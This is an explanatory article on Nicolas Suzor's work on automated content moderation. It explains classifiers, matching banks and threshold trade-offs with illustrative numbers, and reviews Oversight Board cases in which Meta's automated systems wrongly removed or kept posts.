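# Nicolas Suzor on automated content moderation

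## Suzor's roles and how automated moderation works

Nicolas Suzor is an Australian legal scholar who studies how online platforms make and enforce rules about what users may post. He is a law professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and, according to QUT's *Professor Nicolas Suzor*, a chief investigator at two research centres, one on digital media and one on automated decision-making. In his 2019 book *Lawless*, he examines the power that social media companies and search engines have over people's lives and calls for "digital constitutions" to limit it. QUT reported that the Australian government has appointed him to an expert group on artificial intelligence. Since 2020 he has sat on the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta (called Facebook until 2021), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He is one of the Board's 20 members, so its decisions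 are not statements of his own views. The Board's research report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is closer to a statement of his views, since it credits his leadership by name.

### What the Board can require of Meta

Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users post. Very few of Meta's decisions reach the Board. A user who objects to one must first ask Meta to review it, and can appeal to the Board only if Meta stands by its decision. Meta states that the Board's ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. The Board can decide that a post should stay up or come down. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a 2026 decision, the Board found that a deepfake Meta had left up contained hate speech against refugees, and ordered Meta to remove it.

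The Board has much less power beyond the single post it rules on. Meta undertakes to apply a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context, but only "when feasible". The Board also issues recommendations, for example on the wording of a rule or on how Meta tells users about a removal. Meta promises only to consider these and reply in public. According to Meta's own half-yearly account, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta says it has carried out most of them. The Board can therefore order Meta to put a wrongly removed post back on Facebook, but can only give advice about the automated moderation software that removed it.

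Meta funds the Board, which raises a question about the Board's independence. Members contract with the Board rather than Meta, and the company cannot remove them. Meta has also had no part in choosing new members since April 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members*.

The Oversight Board's remit has recently expanded from posts to whole accounts. In December, its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a case about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled. The account's name contained a racial slur, and its profile picture showed fascist and authoritarian rulers from twentieth-century Romania.

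### The path of one post

People post billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every day, far more than any staff could read. Meta said in *How technology detects violations* (2023) that, for most categories, its technology finds more than 90% of violating content before anyone reports it. That figure covers only the content Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure how many violations nobody found or how many removals were mistakes.

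When a user uploads a photograph with a caption, the system can first check whether the picture matches one the platform has already judged. Platforms keep such images and videos in matching banks (Meta calls its version a Media Matching Service bank) and compare new uploads with them using hashes, short strings of data that serve as fingerprints. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that cryptographic hashes don't work for this, because changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore prefer perceptual hashing, which fingerprints features a viewer would notice, such as corners and shapes, so that a cropped or watermarked copy still has a hash similar to the original's. The method's best-known test came after the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019. In the first 24 hours, users tried to upload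 versions of the gunman's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and the company's systems blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload.

When a new upload matches, the platform either acts on it at once or sends it to a person for confirmation, according to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff. The match applies the judgement already made about the original without assessing the new post. Gorwa and colleagues think matching is less prone to error than prediction because somebody has checked the original. But the same picture can be propaganda in one post and news in another, and if the person who judged the original got it wrong, the bank repeats the mistake on every copy. The Board has dealt with this kind of repeated mistake in its cases.

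If the photograph matches nothing, it goes to a classifier, a machine learning model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), a primer that Suzor reviewed before publication, describes how classifiers are usually made. People label a large set of posts as violating or not, and the model learns the statistical patterns that distinguish the two groups. It predicts a score for each new post from those patterns, and the score can be badly wrong when the meaning of a post differs from what its words suggest. Gorwa and colleagues recall that an early version of Perspective, a Google tool for scoring comments, rated the word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and the phrase "I love führer" as 3%. Critics went looking for such examples, so they illustrate the kind of failure to expect, not how often the tool failed.

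At Meta, one model scores a post and a separate system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to reviewers. The second step depends on a confidence threshold, the score above which the platform acts on a post automatically. To use invented figures, a platform might remove everything that scores 0.95 or more, queue anything between 0.70 and 0.95 for review, and leave the rest alone. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that worked this way, with automatic removal only at very high confidence. Meta also uses its technology to resolve user reports when it can analyse the reported post, so a report doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the post.

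The review stage changed in 2026, and an ordinary post sent for review may no longer be read by a person. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that by June, large language models (LLMs) had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and that the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. An LLM is a general model trained on vast amounts of text. It can apply a written rule to a post and give reasons, and Suzor has run experiments on how well LLMs do this. Meta (2026) says that people will keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account.

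The last step is notice and appeal, in which the platform should tell the user what it did and under which rule, and offer a way to contest it. Meta now has an AI assistant meant to make the reasons for a removal and the options for appeal easier to find. In practice, platforms can fall well short of this standard. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, another member of the Board, on people with disabled accounts who often cannot appeal, or who find the procedure opaque or unavailable. Even a prominent user may struggle to get a clear explanation. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Wallace reports that the company first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that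 its automated protections had wrongly reacted to a software tool reading profiles and posts in bursts.

### Why the threshold trades one error for another

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted post wrongly treated as breaking a rule, and a platform that produces many of them is over-enforcing. A false negative is a rule-breaking post that the system misses, and a platform with many of them is under-enforcing. Better models can reduce both, but with any given model the platform has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other, because some permitted posts score higher than some rule-breaking ones. A furious joke between friends may score 0.9 and a politely worded threat 0.6. If the platform sets the threshold low enough to catch the threat, it also removes the joke and every other permitted post that scores above the threshold. If it raises the threshold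 enough to keep the joke, it misses the threat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, chose a higher threshold in January 2025, when he announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down.

How much this matters depends on how rare violations are, which is easiest to see with numbers. The ones that follow are invented. Of 1,000,000 posts, 1% break a rule, so there are 10,000 violations and 990,000 permitted posts. The classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and the platform removes whatever the classifier flags:

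- violations removed: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
- permitted posts removed: 1% of 990,000 = 9,900

The platform has removed 19,400 posts, and about 51% of those removals are errors, although nothing has malfunctioned. Permitted posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so the small share of permitted posts removed by mistake is larger than the number of violations removed, even though the system catches nearly all of them.

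The same classifier is also about 99% accurate, if accuracy means the share of all one million posts that it sorted correctly. Kayyali warns about this kind of claim because a company can quote "99% accurate" without saying which measure it used. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 95%, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, here 49%.

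If the platform raises its threshold, the classifier might catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 0.2% of permitted posts (these figures are also invented).

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted posts removed | Share of removals that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| Higher | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20% |

The higher setting spares 7,920 permitted posts but lets through 1,500 more violations. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. Many people would accept it for crude insults, but few would for images of child abuse. Choosing the setting therefore takes more than arithmetic, and the engineer who does it is making a decision about speech, even if no one describes it that way.

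### What an average hides

An overall error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among users. Suppose 50,000 of the permitted posts in the example come from one group, perhaps speakers of a particular dialect. The group would lose 500 posts at a false positive rate of 1% and 1,500 at 3%. If the group's rate rose from 1% to 3% while everyone else's stayed at 1%, the rate across all permitted posts would rise only from 1% to 1.1%, so a company that published only the overall figure would show almost no change.

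There are good reasons to expect such gaps. Gorwa and colleagues point out that a crude classifier will flag reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a targeted group often use among themselves without hostility, and that the moderator who then sees the post usually cannot tell whether the speaker belongs to the group. They also argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally, because somebody has to pick one definition of offence for it to apply.

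Training data adds to the problem. According to Kayyali, internal Facebook documents leaked in 2020 showed that algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". The wording is imprecise, but it probably means that 77% of the deletions examined were wrong, not that 77% of harmless Arabic posts were deleted. That is far above the 10–20% error rate that Kayyali says platforms have often cited in public. Failures to remove harmful content are also concentrated in particular places. Another of the leaked documents showed that automation took down only 0.2% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

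Meta's newest figures do not settle this question. In November 2026 the company said that its more advanced systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers "on average" and find 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). If both figures are right, the models themselves have improved, because moving a threshold could not have produced both gains. But employees quoted in the same article say that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, which can be true even if Meta's figures are right.

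### The standards the Board applies

Two standards recur in Suzor's argument about platforms and in the Board's decisions. One is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out the responsibility of businesses to respect human rights and address harms they are involved in. The principles cover every company but are voluntary, so no court can penalise Meta for ignoring them.

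The three-part test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states. It requires a limit on expression to be set out clearly in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Platforms don't pass laws, so for them the first part concerns their published rules. The choice of a confidence threshold falls mainly under the last part. A platform would have to show that the violations it catches justify the permitted speech it removes, and that no less restrictive method would work.

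## Why Suzor wants rule-of-law and human rights standards, and what his platform studies found

The three-part test binds states, so anyone who wants to hold Meta to it has to explain why it should also apply to a private company. Suzor has worked on that explanation since at least 2010, when he wrote about the rule of law in virtual communities. *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016), a draft of an article published in 2018, sets out most of the argument, and *Lawless* (2019) extends it.

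### Why contracts are not enough

Suzor starts from the claim that platforms govern. They decide what people can post, whose posts others see and who loses an account, and those decisions shape public life even though no state makes them. Facebook came close to agreeing in 2009, when Zuckerberg described the company's terms of service as a governing document and promised users a say in it. Facebook would treat a vote on new terms as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. By 2012 it had over a billion users, so a binding vote needed more than 300 million people. Only 668,872 voted that year, 88% of them against the company's proposals, and Facebook still dropped its commitment to binding votes.

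To see how much power platforms kept for themselves, Suzor read the terms of service of the 15 largest English-language social media platforms and found that all of them gave the owner broad discretion. Most let the platform close an account at any time, for any reason or none. Facebook's terms, which Instagram's nearly matched, were the most generous to users, letting the company cut off those who broke the "letter or spirit" of its rules or created legal risk for it. Suzor thought even these terms left Facebook almost complete control. All 15 platforms could remove any post, and none offered a formal internal procedure for disputing a removal. Users could in theory bring a legal claim, but six platforms required binding arbitration, and all of them limited their liability, sometimes to about $100. The sample leaves out most major platforms in other languages, and the terms are now a decade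 old.

Suzor gives several reasons why it isn't enough for the law to treat these terms as an ordinary consumer contract and leave users who dislike them free to quit. Hardly anyone reads the terms, so users haven't really agreed to them. Platforms compete little over their rules, and a user who leaves loses touch with everyone who stays. Governments can also pressure a platform to remove a post they could not lawfully censor themselves. The user then has no constitutional right to invoke, because a company removed the post.

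Suzor borrows from the rule of law, the tradition that people with power must act under known rules and not on a whim. The title of his book *Lawless* refers to companies' freedom to make and enforce rules almost as they please, not to lawbreaking. He calls the remedy digital constitutionalism, the project of working out what limits society should place on this power and how to make companies accept them. The 2016 draft lists five concerns: meaningful consent to the rules, transparency, equal and predictable enforcement, due process and human rights.

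### What the demands mean when a machine decides

Lawyers developed these ideals with human officials in mind. Suzor writes in the draft that online "we must also add a distrust of automated decisionmaking", because software carries assumptions about the social world and users often cannot see how it works. The main demands apply fairly directly to classifiers, though he doesn't say what a classifier would have to do to address each of the five concerns.

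Automation makes it harder to give users clear rules. Human moderation already involves two versions of a rule, the short public one and the detailed guidance moderators follow. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, point out that moderators in effect enforce different rules from the ones users see. A classifier adds a third version, made up of its learned patterns and the platform's threshold. Nobody can tell from the words "no nudity" how much bare skin will trigger a removal. To make the rule clear, a platform would have to publish examples of what it removes and what it allows, and probably some account of the confidence level at which its system acts.

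The rule of law requires treating like cases alike. A classifier normally gives the same file the same score every time, but it may give different scores to two posts that mean the same thing in different dialects. To show that it meets the requirement, a platform must measure its errors separately for different groups of users.

A score of 0.97 doesn't tell the user what was wrong with the post. Suzor and colleagues want platforms to tell users which post was at fault, which rule it broke, and which people or automated processes found and judged it. An appeal needs an independent reviewer who can reverse the decision. If software made the decision, the reviewer also needs a way to correct the software. Otherwise, for example, the software will keep removing other copies of a post that was wrongly added to a matching bank.

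### From fair procedure to human rights

Fair procedure is not enough to protect users' speech. A platform could publish a clear ban on criticising the government, enforce it evenly, give reasons, hear appeals, and still silence its users. Suzor's early article concentrates on procedure because people agree about it more readily than about which speech to protect. He still includes human rights among his five concerns, though he calls them perhaps the most contested. He relies on the UN Guiding Principles to apply human rights to platforms. Because the Principles apply to companies as businesses, nobody needs to prove that a company resembles a state.

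Suzor writes in *Lawless* that human rights have become "probably the most powerful tool" for making platforms govern more legitimately. Governments and businesses already profess these values, campaigners can use them to agree on what to demand, and legislators can turn them into binding law. But he warns that human rights "do not enforce themselves". Since rulers rarely give up power voluntarily, he wants courts, legislatures, journalists and researchers to pressure companies, and he calls for new institutions to hold those companies to account.

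Pressure of this kind needs evidence. Suzor, Van Geelen and West (2018), in *Evaluating the Legitimacy of Platform Governance*, wanted scholars to be able to rank companies against human rights values and compare them over time. But outsiders could see very little of what platforms did. Suzor and various co-authors tried several ways to get around this, and their results describe the platforms of the late 2010s, well before Meta handed half of its reviews to LLMs.

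### What users knew about their own removals

Suzor and colleagues read 380 reports from people who had lost posts or accounts. Users sent the reports between November 2015 and August 2017 to Onlinecensorship.org, a website that members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had helped to set up. Most of the reports concerned Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In 108 reports, the user didn't know what content had triggered the penalty. Only 190 users were confident that they understood what the platform had done. An Australian who ran a Facebook page learned only that one of its posts was "malicious or misleading", offered to delete the post, and never found out which one.

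Without explanations from the platform, more than half of the users (214) offered their own theories about its motives. Political bias was suspected by 96, though they disagreed about its direction. A conservative blamed young staff steeped in identity politics, while another user suspected male moderators hostile to feminists. Fifty believed that an algorithm had moderated their posts, and they often thought organised opponents had triggered it with mass complaints.

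That last figure measures only how often users suspected automation, because they had no reliable way to tell a machine's decision from a moderator's. Some couldn't tell whether the platform or another user had removed a post. The 380 people had also chosen to complain and probably felt more aggrieved than most, so the proportions don't describe users in general. The researchers couldn't check their stories either. But the reports are good evidence that these users were confused, since people know best what they don't understand.

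Complaints from other users can also skew moderation before any classifier or moderator looks at a post. In *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, Suzor and Nelson (2024) cite a 2018 study by Duguay, Burgess and Suzor of queer women's experiences on Tinder, Instagram and the video app Vine to support the point that minority groups' posts attract a disproportionate share of flags. Even a reviewer with the same error rate for everyone would then remove more of those groups' permitted posts, because more of them come up for review. Without a proper notice, a woman who lost a post this way could not know who had flagged it or whether software had judged it. Experiences like these can reveal a harm, but they don't measure how common it is or how much of it comes from automation.

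### What researchers could measure from outside

In *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019) looked for a pattern in which images disappeared, after some news reports had accused Instagram of removing pictures of larger women while leaving up those of thin women. Every six hours, the team's software collected the 20 newest images under each of 14 hashtags, such as #curvy and #fitgirl. About a month later, it checked whether each image was still there. Of 120,866 images, 19.8% were gone.

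The researchers then drew a sample of 9,582 images, about half of them missing, and picked out 4,944 pictures of women that did not appear to break Instagram's published rules. They sorted these by body type using a standard set of reference photographs. Because they had deliberately included so many missing images, they adjusted the results to estimate how often such pictures disappeared in the full collection.

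| Body type | Images sorted | Missing after about a month | Estimated share missing in the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 3,879 | 2,169 | 24.1% |
| Mid-range | 524 | 235 | 16.9% |
| Overweight | 541 | 183 | 11.4% |
| All | 4,944 | 2,587 | 22% |

Contrary to the accusation, pictures in the underweight group were about twice as likely to disappear as those in the overweight group. (The paper's figure of 2.48 is larger because it compares odds, meaning missing images divided by surviving ones.) The gap is too big to put down to chance. A second person who sorted 410 of the images agreed closely with the first, but the labels are rough because the underweight group included one body size that the reference scale classes as average.

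Instagram gave no reason when an image was missing, so the researchers could not tell whether the company had removed it or the user had deleted or archived it. They also could not distinguish an algorithm's removals from a moderator's. Witt and colleagues suggest that thin women's pictures may be more visible and so draw more complaints, or that the people who post them may delete more of their own. They nevertheless conclude that Instagram's rules "appear to be interpreted and enforced arbitrarily". The data don't establish this, and they better support the paper's other conclusion, that Instagram's secrecy made it impossible to settle whether the company was biased.

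The 22% in the bottom row is the share of permitted images that disappeared, not the share of removals that were mistakes, although the paper describes it both ways. It is an upper limit on the false positive rate, and would be the true rate only if Instagram had been responsible for every disappearance. Ordinary deletion could explain many of the disappearances, since 19.8% of all collected images also vanished. The confusion about what the 22% measures seems to have spread. Fstoppers' *Understanding Instagram's Oversight Board Decision to Allow Nipples* reports that the Board cited a study, probably this one, as finding that 22% of removed images of women's bodies were false positives. The citation appeared in the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* on two posts that showed transgender and non-binary people bare-chested.

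YouTube gave researchers more to work with because it leaves a notice when a video disappears, which normally indicates whether the uploader, the company or someone with a legal claim had it taken down. In *Playing with machines*, Gray and Suzor (2020) used these notices to study a random sample of 76.7 million videos. The data date from 2016 and 2017, according to the Copyright Evidence database entry *Gray and Suzor (2020)*. Gray and Suzor trained a classifier to pick out about 13 million videos in four disputed categories: full films, video game play, sport, and "hacks", which are tutorials on getting round copy protection.

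Across the whole dataset, videos were most often missing because users had deleted them. Account terminations were the next most common reason, followed by blocks from Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against files that copyright owners supply. Formal takedown notices under American copyright law were the least common. This ranking is a reason for caution about the Instagram figures, because Instagram, unlike YouTube, did not let outsiders see who had removed content.

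Removal rates were very high for films and sport but low for game play, even though game publishers could have claimed copyright in the footage. Most publishers apparently chose not to, and music companies were usually responsible for the gameplay removals that did occur. YouTube itself made most of the removals of hack videos, under its terms of service. Gray and Suzor conclude that people exercised a great deal of discretion within a heavily automated system.

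That discretion makes it hard to separate machine from human decisions even on YouTube. When Content ID blocked a video, software had found the match, but a copyright owner had chosen to block matching videos. If YouTube removed a video for breaking its terms, the notice might name the rule, but it did not show whether a classifier or a moderator had applied it. Removal rates don't reveal mistakes either. A high rate for films could mean YouTube was good at catching piracy, or that it was also taking down lawful commentary. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, later tested Content ID more directly by uploading several thousand videos in private mode, so they knew what they had posted and that no other user had deleted it.

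### Companies are not states

Suzor doesn't ask platforms to behave like states, although one objection to his approach is that a company shouldn't have to. He accepts that a forum for dog owners, for example, may ban talk of politics when a government may not. In *Lawless* he writes that governments have to meet a higher standard because they control armies and police, levy taxes and imprison people, and that it would be "disastrous" to apply the same standard directly to platforms. He asks for what his earlier article calls "thin constitutionalism", which covers how a platform makes and reviews its decisions but doesn't require elections or the other structures of a state.

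This is a good answer on procedure. The dog owners can keep their ban and still tell a member why a post came down. The answer is weaker on which rules a company may have at all. The three-part test allows limits on speech only for a legitimate aim, and a platform might ban nudity because advertisers dislike it. The test was written for states and doesn't settle whether that aim is legitimate. Suzor concedes there is little consensus yet on how far a company's human rights responsibilities go.

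The language of constitutions and rights can also help the companies it is meant to restrain, because a platform that publishes principles and statistics may look accountable while keeping all its discretion. Suzor and colleagues warn that a company can use transparency reports as "theater to ward off claims for greater accountability".

### The cost of reasons and appeals

The other objection is that platforms are too big to give everyone reasons and a hearing. Witt and colleagues estimate that Instagram users upload about 95 million photos and videos a day. They accept that errors are inevitable at that scale and that stricter standards would burden users as well as the company. Suzor and colleagues reply that platforms present "a false dichotomy between efficiency and due process". A platform that penalises someone for a post presumably knows which post it was, so it can include a link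 to it in the notice with little extra work.

The number of people needed to handle appeals depends on how much care each appeal gets. Suppose Instagram removed posts at the rate in the first invented example, 19,400 per million. That would be about 1.8 million removals a day, and if users appealed against 5% of them, there would be about 92,000 appeals. At one minute each, around 190 people could review them in an eight-hour day. At half an hour each, which would leave time to consider the context and write proper reasons, Instagram would need nearly 5,800 people. Witt and colleagues report that about 15,000 people were reviewing content for Facebook and Instagram at the time, so careful appeals for Instagram alone would have taken more than a third of them. That is expensive but possible, and language models that could write sound reasons would reduce the number of people needed.

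Even perfect appeals correct only the mistakes that somebody contests. The legal scholar evelyn douek argues in "Content Moderation as Administration" for looking at how the whole moderation system performs, not only at individual posts. Suzor and colleagues largely agree. They want platforms to give independent researchers detailed data on individual decisions, not just total removals, so that outsiders can look for bias across the system.

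Legislators have since taken up part of this. *The need for greater transparency* (Rogers, 2025) notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act both recognise the importance of transparency in moderation. York, who co-wrote the 2019 transparency study, evidently considers the matter unresolved, since *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) calls for accountability to keep pace with automation.

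## What the Oversight Board found about automated removals

Outside researchers can rarely tell whether software or a person removed a post. The Oversight Board can ask Meta directly, and its decisions contain some of the most detailed public accounts of how automated moderation goes wrong.

A panel of five unnamed Oversight Board members prepares each standard decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. The Board warns that a decision doesn't necessarily represent every member's view. An unnamed "working group of Oversight Board members" wrote *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), which draws lessons from several cases. Suzor does not appear to have commented publicly on the cases below, though other members sometimes do. Quartz reported, for example, that Khaled Mansour posted on X about a case from Gaza.

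### The breast cancer post

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for "Pink October", an international campaign to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity detected the post, and Facebook's system removed it without human involvement. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Facebook's rules banned most pictures of female nipples but made an explicit exception for breast cancer awareness.

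The user asked Facebook to review the removal and then appealed to the Board. Facebook learned of the error only after the Board had selected the case. It restored the post in early December, when the October campaign was long over. The Board issued its decision on January 28, 2021.

Facebook argued that the Board should not hear the case because the company and the user now agreed that the post should stay up. The Board replied that its charter requires a disagreement only at the moment the user finishes Facebook's own appeals process. Otherwise, Facebook could avoid review of any case by correcting its error after the Board picked the case. The Board added that the user had lost the whole campaign month and still had a right to a full explanation.

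Facebook also asked the Board to consider the outcome and not the method, since the removal was wrong whether or not a person had reviewed it. That is true for this user, but the Board answered that when software does all the enforcing, the policy is in effect part of the code, and hearing the case allowed it to advise Facebook on automation. The remedy also depends on the method. Retraining a moderator would not fix a system that cannot recognize Portuguese words in a picture, and that system would keep removing similar posts.

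The removal failed two parts of the three-part test. Facebook's rules were not clear enough, because Instagram's guidelines mentioned breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but not breast cancer awareness. Facebook's notice cited only those guidelines, and the company did not tell Instagram users that Facebook's fuller rules took precedence. The Board accepted that the nudity rule had the legitimate aim of helping to prevent the spread of child abuse images and of intimate images shared without consent, though it noted that separate rules already banned both. It found the removal disproportionate because Facebook had no reason to take down information of public interest. The Board accepted that Facebook needs software to find possible violations and that some images are harmful enough to justify immediate automated removal. It objected to software enforcing the nudity rule without an audit or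 an appeal to a person.

The Board also raised concerns about sex discrimination. Because Facebook's rules treat male and female nipples differently, the Board inferred that enforcement mistakes will probably affect women more. It gave no error rates for men and women. In *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, a submission from a Brazilian research centre, Monteiro, Martins and colleagues argued that the rule also harms trans men who have not had surgery, because Facebook in effect decides their gender for them when it removes their photographs.

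The Board made six recommendations about automation and notices. It asked Facebook to:

- improve its detection of text in images, so that it stops flagging breast cancer awareness posts by mistake;
- tell users which specific rule it has applied to them;
- tell users when automation has taken action against their posts;
- let users appeal to a person when software removes a post under the nudity rule;
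- continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and reverse the mistakes;
- publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed.

It also asked Facebook to correct Instagram's guidelines and explain which set of rules prevails.

Meta (2023) records that by late February 2021 the company had committed to act on three recommendations and was still assessing three others. In July 2021 it introduced better detection of text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), in 30 days of early 2023 this change helped send human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. The figure counts all the extra posts sent to reviewers, including any they then removed. Progress on transparency was slower. In December 2023 the Board was still asking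 Meta to show that it told users about automation and to make further progress on publishing the reversal figures.

### A mistake that a matching bank repeated

In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer made the mistake and software repeated it, whereas in the breast cancer case the software itself misjudged a picture. A Facebook user posted the cartoon in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It imitated the crest of Colombia's national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer wrongly added it to a matching bank of content linked to criminal organisations. Meta said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so the safeguard evidently failed. In January 2022, 16 months after the cartoon was posted, Meta's system matched it to the bank and removed it.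 The post had received three views and no reports.

When the user appealed, Meta wrongly kept the post down under a different rule, on incitement to violence. Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) succeeded, and Meta later reversed the remaining removals too. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon out of the bank, where that one entry had caused all the removals.

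The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images when many users appeal and win, to set a time limit for removing wrongly banked images from the banks, and to publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that teams without such a recheck were building one. It said it was also testing a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of repeated false positives.

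Matching banks can also fail because an image is missing from them. In 2024 the Board examined two sexualised fakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had banked the American image because of press coverage. The Indian image had no such coverage, so Meta did not bank it until the Board asked about it. This approach would probably give even less protection to a private person whose picture never makes the news.

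### An appeal decided by the same classifier

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, people posted much more violent footage. Meta temporarily lowered the confidence thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, accepting more false positives. In November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta's software removed the video as graphic content, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No person looked at the video at either stage, and an appeal that relies on a classifier's score is unlikely to reveal that the score was wrong.

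After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rule prohibited. Even if it did, Meta said, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. The Board agreed, but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending the restored video to adults, which limited its reach for no good reason. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a policy of removing footage of possible war crimes whenever there is doubt.

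It is less clear that the lowered threshold caused this removal. The Board said only that it "may have" made the problem worse, and if the video's score was high, the system might have removed it under the usual settings too. The case is better evidence that the appeals process was defective. Five members decided it under an expedited procedure, without a vote of the full Board. They repeated earlier recommendations but made no new ones. According to PBS, Meta said it would take no further action on the video, which it had already restored, and would publish no more updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations.

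### Twelve reports of a post that stayed up

The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* concerns under-enforcement. In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains "that hang themselves". The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile. Eleven people filed 12 reports about the post. Meta's software, which selects reports for human review, closed 10 of them. It gave the first hate speech report a low score for severity and likely spread and treated the later ones as duplicates, so no person reviewed any of the hate speech reports.

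Two reports under the rule on suicide reached human reviewers, who both found no violation. On appeal, another human review reached the same result. Meta told the Board that the reviewers had strictly followed its internal guidance, which treated an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea, not on people. Automation only partly explains the case, although the Board's 2024 paper presents it as a failure of automated systems. Sending more of the reports to people would probably not have helped under the same guidance. The Board recommended changing that guidance and making clear that the suicide rule protects groups as well as individuals. Meta removed the post and disabled the user's account after the Board took the case.

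### When Meta disables an account

Mistakes harm users more when the penalty is the loss of an account. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board reviewed a permanent ban for the first time. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, mainly because two posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for not reviewing the threats promptly, since the company acted only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew.

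The Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said that software had banned them with no human oversight. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called many of these reports anecdotal, but it drew up principles under which companies should tell users what part automation played in a review or penalty and let them explain in writing why a ban is wrong. The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if the company runs "the same decision through the same automated process" and expects a different result. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell also wants platforms to tell users whether and how they used AI.

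The Board asked for less human involvement in this case than in the 2021 breast cancer case, where it wanted users to be able to appeal to a person against any automated removal under the nudity rule. In 2026 it said companies should use advances in AI to improve reviews and give priority to human review in "edge cases". It considered this especially important where someone can lose an account over a single violation. Because the 2026 case was a pilot, the Board offered these points as guidance for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

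### Why the cases don't give an error rate

These cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. Most come from users whose appeals to Meta failed, and the Board chooses a few that raise important problems. Whether Meta wrongly removed a thousand posts in a year or a hundred million, the Board could find 30 striking mistakes. The share of decisions the Board overturns is therefore a very poor measure of Meta's accuracy.

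The cases are also a poor guide to which kind of error is more common. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, counted only eight times the Board had thought a post should come down. That may reflect which cases the Board chose rather than how rarely Meta misses harmful posts.

The Board has tried to obtain better figures. In the Colombian case, Meta fully answered 24 of its 26 questions but only partially answered the one about the matching banks' error rates. Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy for each policy. It checked how many times it had removed the cartoon, but barred the Board from publishing the number. The 98% is the success rate of appeals about one image, not the error rate of Meta's matching banks.

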